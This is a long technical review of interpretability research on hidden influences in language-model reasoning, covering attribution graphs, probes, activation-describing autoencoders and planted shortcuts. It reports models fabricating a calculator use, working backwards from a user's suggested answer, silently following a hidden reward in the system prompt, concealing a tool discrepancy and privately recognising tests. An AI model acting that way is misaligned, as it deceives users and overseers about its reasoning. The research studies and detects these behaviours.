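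A standard attribution graph omits inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when a question looks familiar. If a model makes up an answer because these features were suppressed, the graph won't show them.

Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. In the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the original and the copy responded in similar directions. Their responses diverged considerably over later layers, so a graph is better evidence about short paths than long ones.

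### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to compare three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model could do the calculation in one of them, but the other two required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly.

| Problem | Written reasoning | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
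| √0.64 | Gives the square root | The model computes the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423), no suggested answer | Claims to use a calculator | No visible calculation |
| cos(23423), user suggests a final answer of 4 | Gives 0.8 as the cosine | The model divides 4 by 5 |

In the third example, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Just before the model writes the value of the cosine, features for the suggested "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate a group of features that represents dividing by 5. This leads to features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and then to features that promote the digit 8. The model writes 0.8, multiplies it by 5 and gets the user's answer.

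Checking the arithmetic would hardly reveal this. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by inhibiting each group of features, setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value. Inhibiting the groups for 4 / 5 = 0.8 or for the digit 8 made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the answer away from 0.8. These changes in output are better evidence than the accompanying drops in later features, because the intervention method guarantees some of those drops.

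The researchers also changed the number that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. On the square-root problem, the model always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. This comparison is probably the most convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or the feature labels.

The evidence for the made-up calculation is weaker. The model had no calculator, so its written account is certainly false, but the graph can't establish that the number was a pure guess. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model might use statistical knowledge, since cosines of random angles are often close to 1 or −1. About 29% of them are above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if all values were equally likely. A model could use this pattern to improve its guesses, and the graph could have missed that computation.

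The working-backwards example comes close to meeting all four conditions for a latent reasoning bias. The second is the least certain, because a model that can't do the calculation has some reason to trust a user who has done it. Even so, the written reasoning falsely presents 0.8 as the result of evaluating a cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in this example, which they describe as somewhat artificial. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This graph doesn't show why the model relied on the user's answer. They suggest that features related to sycophancy might be involved, but the cause would lie in the attention patterns, which the method freezes. Neuronpedia describes versions of the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, so outside researchers can look for similar cases without access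 to Haiku.

### A first guess that prolongs the reasoning

An early answer can also come from the question, without a user's suggestion. Dang and colleagues measure this first guess by immediately closing the thinking section and forcing the model to answer. They collect 64 such answers to each question, using several wordings. They then let the model reason normally and measure how far the guesses are from its final answer. For numerical questions the distance is the average absolute difference, and for multiple-choice questions it is the share of guesses that differ.

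DeepSeek-R1's first guess for the number of times "r" appears in "strawberry" was 2. It counted three in its reasoning but kept checking the result. On a competition mathematics problem with the answer 211, its first guess was about 20.

The researchers split each task's questions into two halves by the distance between the guess and the final answer. The last column of the table shows how much longer the reasoning was in the half with larger distances.

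| Task and model | Accuracy of first guess | Accuracy after reasoning | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32% |
| Counting letters, QwQ 32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 21% |
| Counting letters, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30% |
| Logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | 42% |
| Logic puzzles, QwQ 32B | 29.7% | 51.6% | 26% |
| Logic puzzles, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 27.2% | 21% |
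| AIME 2024 mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 23% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, QwQ 32B | 0.0% | 73.3% | 32% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 0.0% | 63.3% | 43% |

Judging by the accuracies, the first guess usually isn't the final answer on these tasks. DeepSeek-R1 rarely guesses a competition answer correctly but solves most of the problems after reasoning, so much of its accuracy must come from the reasoning.

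Dang and colleagues tested whether the extra length just reflects harder questions by measuring how long the model took to reach its first complete answer. They found that this hardly varied with the distance. Most of the difference came afterwards, when the model kept re-examining an answer it already had. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though a question could be easy to work through once and still be hard to verify.

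They then deleted the question from R1-Distill-Qwen 14B's prompt as soon as the model had produced an answer in its reasoning, and let it continue. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 54%, depending on the task. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting. It rose from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30.

However, deleting the question removes both the first guess and the text a model would need to check its work, so we would expect less checking even if there had been no guess. Comparing the two halves of the letter-counting questions helps to separate these effects. The model first gave an answer after about 245 tokens on average. If that position was similar in both halves, the deletion cut the remaining reasoning by about 30% where the guess was close to the final answer and by about 40% where it was far away. A conflict therefore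 seems to account for some of the shortening, but probably not most of it.

The second intervention changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues selected 500 letter-counting questions where the guess was close to the final answer and fine-tuned the model on statements giving wrong answers to them. For comparison, they trained another copy on wrong statements about other questions. The reasoning averaged 455 tokens after training on the relevant statements and 356 after training on the unrelated ones. Correct statements about 500 questions with a large conflict shortened the reasoning, which averaged 412 tokens compared with 601.

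This is the best evidence that the guess itself prolongs reasoning, because the question stays in place and the comparison controls for the training. But the statements also changed the final answers. Accuracy was 83.4% with the relevant wrong statements and 89.5% with the unrelated ones, so the model sometimes answered from the planted belief instead of its count. It might also have recalled the belief as a fact at any point in its reasoning, not only as a first impression.

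The internal evidence is less direct. The model paid more than four times as much attention to the question when it wrote reflective words such as "wait" as it did otherwise. Probes also showed that activations at the question's tokens are closely related to the first guess. Attention heads could therefore retrieve the guess by attending to the question, but a model that was rereading the question to check its work would produce the same pattern.

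It can be sensible for a model to check its answer again when its reasoning conflicts with its first guess. Suppose the reasoning is right 90% of the time and the first guess 50% of the time, independently, and that mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong answers. The reasoning is then wrong in about 3% of cases where the two agree and about 16% of cases where they disagree. This argument applies to DeepSeek-R1 on letter counting, where more than half of its first guesses are right. It hardly applies to competition mathematics, where the guesses are nearly always wrong and so almost always disagree with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

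Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the guess's influence. Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen 14B on short solutions cut the length of its letter-counting responses by about half, but responses to the questions with more conflict were still 27% longer than the others, down from 32%.

### How often models disclose a hint

Researchers can measure disclosure more directly by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a suggested answer, keep the cases where the model switches to the suggestion, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers used this approach in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) summarises that study and similar ones as finding that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often fail to mention misleading hints that influenced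 them.

Such experiments provide evidence for the first and fourth conditions, but they do not show when the hint takes effect. A model might adopt the suggested option before writing anything, or it might reason normally until a doubtful step and then favour the suggestion.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for the effect in the activations of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. They used three kinds of hint, and each hint pointed to every option in turn:

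- an expert's suggestion
- an earlier answer that the researchers had put in the model's mouth
- a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct

The planted earlier answer changed the model's response most often, and the tag did so least often. The researchers call a response "motivated" if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested option, "aligned" if the model would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. The model rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one, which suggests that the hint caused most changes, rather than random variation.

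They removed responses that openly mentioned the hint, then trained probes on the residual stream. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could distinguish motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC between 65% and 82%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motivated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing would give 50%.

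They also compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the full reasoning and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. This comparison covered only motivated and aligned responses, because resistance is obvious from the final answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes applied at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of the model's behaviour, while GPT-5 nano was only prompted. This is good evidence that the activations contain useful information, but a stronger or specially trained model might get more from the written reasoning.

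### Why an early prediction doesn't make the reasoning idle

A probe can predict a switch without detecting any plan to justify the hint. A model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway, so a probe that only measured uncertainty would probably beat chance. Dang and colleagues found the model's first guess in its activations, so a probe could also succeed by comparing that guess with the suggested option. If the two differ and the model later chooses the suggestion, the response is likely to count as motivated. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes use or whether those features affect the answer.

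Another probe predicted which option had been suggested. On exam questions with an expert's suggestion, its accuracy at layer 20 of Qwen was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be right, but the hint was in the prompt throughout, so attention heads could access it at any time. The low accuracy in the middle shows only that this probe could not recover the hint at those tokens.

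The probe's high accuracy at the end doesn't mean that the model followed the hint, either. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe could usually recover the hint even when the model had rejected it. A model that weighs a hint and then rejects it would naturally represent both options.

The written reasoning may still affect the final answer even if that answer can be predicted perfectly beforehand. In the cosine example, the features active before "0.8" point to a final answer of 4, but the model still writes 0.8 and multiplies it by 5. If someone changed the written value to 0.6, the model might well answer 3. The reasoning would then be unfaithful about where 0.8 came from but still affect the answer.

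Researchers could test this by swapping the written reasoning between prompts. They would take reasoning that a model wrote with a hint, place it after the same question without the hint, and ask for the answer. If the model still chose the suggested option, the hint would be affecting the answer through the written reasoning. They would also place reasoning written without the hint after the prompt that includes the hint. If the model then switched to the suggested option, the hint would be affecting the answer directly.

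### Reading activations as text

Probes can detect only what researchers have thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that avoids this restriction. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, rewarding accurate reconstruction. The trained systems explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations, and the researchers have applied them to models as large as Claude Opus 4.6.

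In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report tool results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it later outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. The early answer was correct and relying on it was reasonable, but the model should have reported the discrepancy.

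Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a clearer conflict with the user's request. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions that referred to the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between them at a single token of the prompt produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This shows that the information about the reward affects the answer, which a description alone can't show. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers warn that it depends on the prompt.

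Researchers can use the same method to look for signs that a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions during coding, even though the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. The figure for ordinary use of Claude was under 1%. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description referred to a test, so a small error rate per token could have inflated the totals. The low figure for ordinary use makes this less of a concern, but the describing model might also name a benchmark only because the problems have a recognisable format.

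Descriptions can be false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no independent record of what a model believes. Each description takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so Anthropic considers it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript.

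## Errors in mathematics traced to the start of the prompt

The earlier cases start with a suspected influence, such as a stray number or a user's opinion, and look for what carries it inside the model, but researchers can also start with a wrong answer and work backwards. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes by small open models on four standard benchmarks this way. In one mathematics problem, most of the attribution went to the first token of the prompt and very little to the reasoning after it. They concluded that the model had an inherent predisposition towards the wrong answer. But language models direct a lot of attention to the first token of almost any text, so the same pattern might appear whatever caused the error.

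### From a wrong token back to the prompt

For each mistake, Tan and colleagues identified the first wrong token in the answer, using four language models and human annotators. They then looked for an alternative token that would have put the answer back on track. The quantity they explain is the logit difference:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token).

In one case, a user asked Qwen3 0.6B for a travel plan without commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable.

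Both logits come from the same prompt, so the method doesn't need a contrast pair. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides Δℓ among the activations in the last layer, divides each share among the activations that produced it, and continues back to the input tokens. A single backward pass with modified gradient rules does all of this. The relevance of a residual stream h at one layer and token is approximately

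R = Σₖ hₖ · ∂Δℓ/∂hₖ,

and a positive value favours the wrong token. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two prompts, but this formula uses the activation itself. A large activation can therefore receive a lot of relevance even if it is identical on every prompt.

To build a graph, the researchers trace the relevance of one residual stream back to the streams in an earlier layer, which gives the edges between them. They drop streams with relevance below 0.01, keep the largest edges that together make up 85% of the total between two layers, and discard anything that doesn't lead to the final token. The graph shows which tokens matter at which layers, but not what their activations represent.

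### How often the maps explained an error

The method needs a single alternative token that corrects the answer, and most failures didn't have one. The last column of the table is approximate because it comes from the sample sizes in the researchers' checks of annotator agreement.

| Benchmark | Failures | Suitable for attribution | Explained by a map, in the annotated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
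| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% | 12 of 19 |
| GAIA2 (tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% | no figure |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |

On these figures, the maps explain roughly 13% of all MATH failures. This estimate depends on judgement, since the two annotators at first agreed on only half of the MATH cases. They reached 88% agreement after discussing the categories, but measured this only on EvalPlus.

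In most of the explained cases, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, the word "commas" hardly counted against the comma in Qwen3 0.6B, but clearly did in the 4B model. The scores identify tokens that affect the prediction. In 60 test cases, masking an average of 1.7 top-scoring tokens changed the model's wrong prediction, compared with 3.7 for a plain gradient method. A comparison with masking random tokens would have made this evidence more convincing.

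Tan and colleagues also found that relevance became more negative in larger models, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. Some of this trend follows from the arithmetic, because relevance divides up Δℓ, which is negative whenever a model prefers the right token.

### The first token as a possible bias

In the contested MATH example, relevance quickly concentrates on a few paths dominated by what Tan and colleagues call the beginning-of-sequence token. The Qwen3 prompts they show begin with a marker that opens the user's turn, which is probably the token they mean. They conclude that biases in deep layers suppressed the evidence from the reasoning. They present the graph as an example of a wider pattern, but don't report how many errors fit it.

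Attention to the first token could act as a default preference for one answer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates the first token, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Its activations are therefore the same for every problem, and a head that attends to it always adds the same vector, scaled by the attention weight. If that vector favours "0" over "1", attending to the first token raises the logit for "0" relative to "1". Anything that raises both logits equally should cancel out in Δℓ, which makes the remaining relevance harder to dismiss.

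### Why relevance may collect there anyway

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something, usually the first token. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other common models, although it carries little information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that attending to the first token is useful because it stops tokens from mixing too much.

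The first position can act as a sink even when it holds an ordinary token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the beginning-of-sequence token with the 16th token of a text. In Llama 2 7B, the sink score of the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that attend strongly to the first token also tend to matter less in the deeper layers of three models, including Qwen3 4B, based on MMLU scores after removing heads one at a time. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) finds that the gradient of the training loss is most concentrated at the first token in every model tested. This is a further reason to expect high relevance there, since relevance multiplies an activation by a gradient. Activations at the first token are also often huge, so it could score highly without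 any error.

Researchers often leave the beginning-of-sequence token out of their maps. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to trace neurons in Llama 3.1 8B back to the input, and ignored attribution to this token in all their experiments. Tan and colleagues also exclude special tokens when they scale their maps of input tokens, because attention sinks often give these tokens disproportionately large relevance. It is inconsistent to treat this effect as a nuisance in one map and as the cause of an error in another.

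Some researchers dispute that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. The sink here can't encode information about the problem, because the problem comes after the first token.

### Controls that would decide between the readings

| Control | What it would test | Did Tan and colleagues run it? |
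|---|---|---|
| Graphs of correct answers to similar problems | Whether the first token gets less relevance when the model is right | No |
| Other attribution rules | Whether the pattern depends on the method | Only for masking tokens and for how concentrated the scores are |
| Changing the first token's contribution | Whether this corrects the error | No |

In 23 failures from three benchmarks, the first token's average share of relevance rose from about 0.15 in early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 in later ones. The researchers report this pattern in all three benchmarks, so it isn't specific to mathematics. It may not be specific to errors either, which makes the lack of correct answers for comparison more important.

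The closest thing to a control compares different model sizes on one number theory problem. In Qwen3 0.6B, which preferred the wrong token, the first token's average contribution was −0.145, so it slightly favoured the right answer. In the 1.7B model, which preferred the right token, the contribution was +0.100. If the first token created a harmful predisposition, the signs should be reversed. However, this is only one problem, and the published components don't add up to the total relevance, although by definition they should.

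The analysis also includes "self bias", the relevance at the final token that does not come directly from other tokens. This would include information that earlier layers had already moved from the reasoning to the final token, so a high value is weak evidence that the model ignored the reasoning.

An intervention would be more decisive. It could adjust the final token's attention to the first token to match its usual level on problems the model solves, then check whether the wrong digit is still the most likely prediction. Deleting the first token would be a worse test because it could disrupt correct answers too. Barbero and colleagues found that removing the beginning-of-sequence token harms models trained with it. Patching in the first token's activations from another problem would change nothing, because they are identical across problems. Running the method on an untrained network would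 also show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

Even if the first token's influence were confirmed, it would meet only the third condition for a latent reasoning bias. The first condition requires a systematic effect, such as the model choosing "0" too often across many problems with different correct answers.

### A statistical fingerprint of wrong steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) included a comparison with correct answers, which Tan and colleagues did not. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, published at ICLR 2026, they introduced circuit-based reasoning verification, in which they trained a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps from their attribution graphs. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph at the last token of each step.

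They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers: how many features are active and how strongly, how they are spread across layers, how densely they connect, and how certain the model is about the next token. They trained the classifier on these numbers to identify wrong steps. A larger model labelled the steps, and for logic and arithmetic a program had to confirm the labels. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution.

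The table gives the AUC in percent, where 50 is guessing. The best other method uses output probabilities or hidden states.

| Training task | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

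The classifier beats the alternatives on the task it was trained for, including on arithmetic problems of different lengths. But even on arithmetic, it would produce many false alarms because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. Catching 95% of these errors would also flag 37% of the correct steps, so about 97% of the flagged steps would be correct.

Transfer between tasks is poor, and two of the scores are below chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks have different signatures of error. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern for models that answer from retrieved documents. Across several datasets, wrong answers had shallower, sparser graphs that depended on a few central nodes. The two results are compatible because these datasets all involve the same kind of task.

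The graphs may also reflect the consequences of an error, because they were built at the end of a step, when the model had already written the mistake. When the researchers instead built the graph before the model wrote the step, the AUC for arithmetic fell from 92.5 to 86.0. The remaining signal can't come from the written mistake, but it could come from the difficulty of the step.

Zhao and colleagues tested two errors by changing the activation of features in the model. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was highly active in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model's answer changed from −42 to the correct −41.

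The researchers take this as evidence that the signatures are "causally implicated in errors". The interventions show that these features affected the next operation, but they don't explain why the first feature was too active or the second too weak. Suppressing "multiply" just before the output might correct this mistake whatever its cause. They also changed single features, not the overall graph structure that the classifier uses, and two successes don't show how often such edits would work or how many correct steps they would spoil.

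A fingerprint of error is therefore much weaker evidence than an identified bias. It indicates that a step resembles earlier mistakes, which may have had many causes, but it doesn't identify an irrelevant factor behind them. A fingerprint can also miss biases, since a model that lets ethnicity affect a loan decision might have a normal-looking graph and might reach the correct decision.

### Influence through text the model has already written

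Many attribution methods for generated text score only the prompt, so they omit any influence that passes through the model's own earlier sentences. Suppose a word problem says that Ann has 3 boxes, each holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The second line gets its 12 from the first line, so a method that measures only direct influence from the prompt might attribute the second line to the 2 pens alone.

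Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, restore the missing influence with a method called CAGE. It scores each generated sentence against the prompt and everything written before it, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. If A is the table of these direct scores, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

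where A² covers paths with one intermediate sentence, A³ those with two, and so on. If the second line takes 0.6 of its score from the first line and 0.4 from the 2 pens, and the first line depends equally on the other two facts, the three facts get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured how many relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With a method that removes sentences one at a time, the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.26 to 0.44, but with integrated gradients it fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. The measure assumes that the model uses every relevant sentence about equally, which may not be true. In deletion tests, which don't make this assumption, CAGE was more faithful in every comparison, by an average of 11% to 16%.

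Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that a model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. The prompt also shaped those earlier tokens, so a map of direct influence can understate the prompt's total influence. In the janitor's case, direct attribution might link the rejection to the sentence about suspicious income, while CAGE could trace that sentence back to the word for ethnicity.

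CAGE models how influence might flow between pieces of text, and Walker and Ewetz don't claim that it describes the network's internal computation. Removing negative scores hides any factor that makes an answer less likely. The first token could also distort the results if the underlying method gives it a large score. For example, if five successive sentences each take 30% of their score from the first token and the rest from the previous sentence (or, for the first sentence, from the problem), the first token ends up with 83% of the total. Excluding it before scaling the scores would prevent this, but would also hide any real effect it has.

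## Testing attribution where the right answer is known

Nobody has an independent record of why a model got a mathematics problem wrong, so there is nothing to check an attribution map against. Researchers can instead test the attribution method with two kinds of control. In a positive control, they plant a shortcut in a model, such as a name that determines the answer, and check whether the method finds it. In a negative control, they apply the method to a network that has learned nothing, usually one with random weights, where it should find nothing.

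### A planted actor

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They picked two actors arbitrarily and inserted the name of one, the "Good" actor, into a few positive training reviews and the name of the other, the "Bad" actor, into a few negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained an inserted name. The table shows accuracy on test reviews with different names, averaged over four trained models.

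| Review | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even names that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points when they appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews.

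The researchers then used path patching on 200 positive reviews with the Bad actor, replacing the actor's name with a random name of the same gender and token length. Head 2 in layer 11 had by far the largest direct effect on the answer, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. The layer 11 head also attended more to the planted name than to random names. The MLP blocks had almost no direct effect, but they, especially the first, supplied much of the information these heads read.

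The evidence from Eshuijs and colleagues shows only that information favouring one label is already present at the name. They conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole review, but the heads write their result at the last token, where the model can access the whole text.

To test this circuit, they copied its activations from a run with the Bad actor into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the Bad actor was in the text. The circuit therefore reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, missing a substantial part even though the shortcut was simple and the researchers had planted it.

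They also turned their findings into a detector, head-based token attribution. It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label, then gives token i the score

Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW), summed over the selected heads.

Here Aᵢ is the head's attention from the last token to token i, xᵢ is the residual stream at token i before the head's layer, and W combines the head's value and output weights. LD is the logit difference between the two labels. A token scores highly if a head attends to it and the information the head copies from it favours a label. Computing the scores takes one run of the model, while LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered texts, took 3,000 runs.

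The researchers compared the Bad actor's scores with those of random names in 1,000 reviews. Their detector and LIME both separated the two better than integrated gradients, and their detector left the widest gap, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. This test was fairly favorable to the detector, because they designed the detector after seeing how the shortcut worked and compared scores only at the names.

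Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the Good actor, where it was still 11 points. This may be partly because the patching had covered only the Bad actor.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a bias

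Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names they had planted. An analyst who suspects a particular bias has a similar advantage, because they only need attribution to confirm or reject the suspicion. Discovering an unsuspected bias is much harder, as tests between 2020 and 2022 showed for older methods, which score the words or pixels of the input instead of internal components.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented tokens into the training data of text classifiers and made those tokens determine the label. To verify that the models had learned this rule, the researchers tested them on texts labelled the same way. The models were almost 100% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured what share of the planted tokens ranked at the top of each attribution.

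The results depended heavily on seemingly minor details. In BERT, an older language model, scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector put 87% to 100% of the planted tokens at the top, while averaging the components of the same vector found less than half. Integrated gradients found a single planted token in film reviews 99% of the time when the path started from a mask token, but 28% when it started from padding. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) similarly reports that methods disagree about the same trained model, so at least some of the apparent bias comes from the method.

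A correct attribution map may not persuade people that a model is flawed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. Attribution maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. The researchers also asked 54 people whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. The median rating for a model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the attribution method, and some participants still recommended it.

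A later study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether attribution maps help an analyst who doesn't know what to look for. One model estimated bone age from hand X-rays and had learned to associate a hospital tag with children before puberty. On images with the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. But an analyst who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and on those the maps showed no conclusive sign of the shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for an analyst who knew about it.

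The evidence on untagged images is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. For three of the four attribution methods, the defective model's maps differed from a normal model's, with a similarity of at most 0.42, where 1 means identical. An analyst would still need a normal model for comparison and have to work out what the difference meant.

The maps also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. On dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the tag more closely in the normal model (0.76) than in the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

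The 2022 study included 200 participants. Those who were not warned about shortcuts gave the defective model a median rating of 3 out of 5, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the group using concept activation rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. Concept activation tests for concepts that the user names in advance.

This problem is especially serious for latent biases because, by definition, the output doesn't mention the factor, so the analyst gets no clue from it. Looking inside the model doesn't solve it, since the analyst must already suspect a factor to build a contrast pair. Pairs that differ only in ethnicity can't reveal the preference for Spanish speakers that Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found in QwQ-32B with their automated search.

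*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for surface patterns that a text classifier may rely on. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a label. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

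They applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa on six. The one pattern neither classifier relied on was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of its label about tenfold in the training data. A correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to use it.

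Ravuru and Srivastava checked their results against shortcuts that earlier research had established, not ones they had planted, so the language model proposing patterns may have read about them. In two sets of sentiment data, where they expected no shortcuts, they confirmed none of the 13 patterns they could test. This is a useful but easy negative control, because replacing "wonderful" with "superb" removes a word without changing the sentiment. *UNMASK* can't find shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning that a short program can't detect, and it doesn't show where in the model a shortcut is.

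Auditing games test discovery more directly, because the analysts don't know what the organisers have planted. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. Such results also need a negative control. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no planted quirk. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor correctly reported no hidden quirk in only 8% of attempts, and usually reported a made-up goal of maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

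### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An analyst can suspect the right bias but misidentify its mechanism, because an intervention may change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

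The basic planted unit has the activation

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b),

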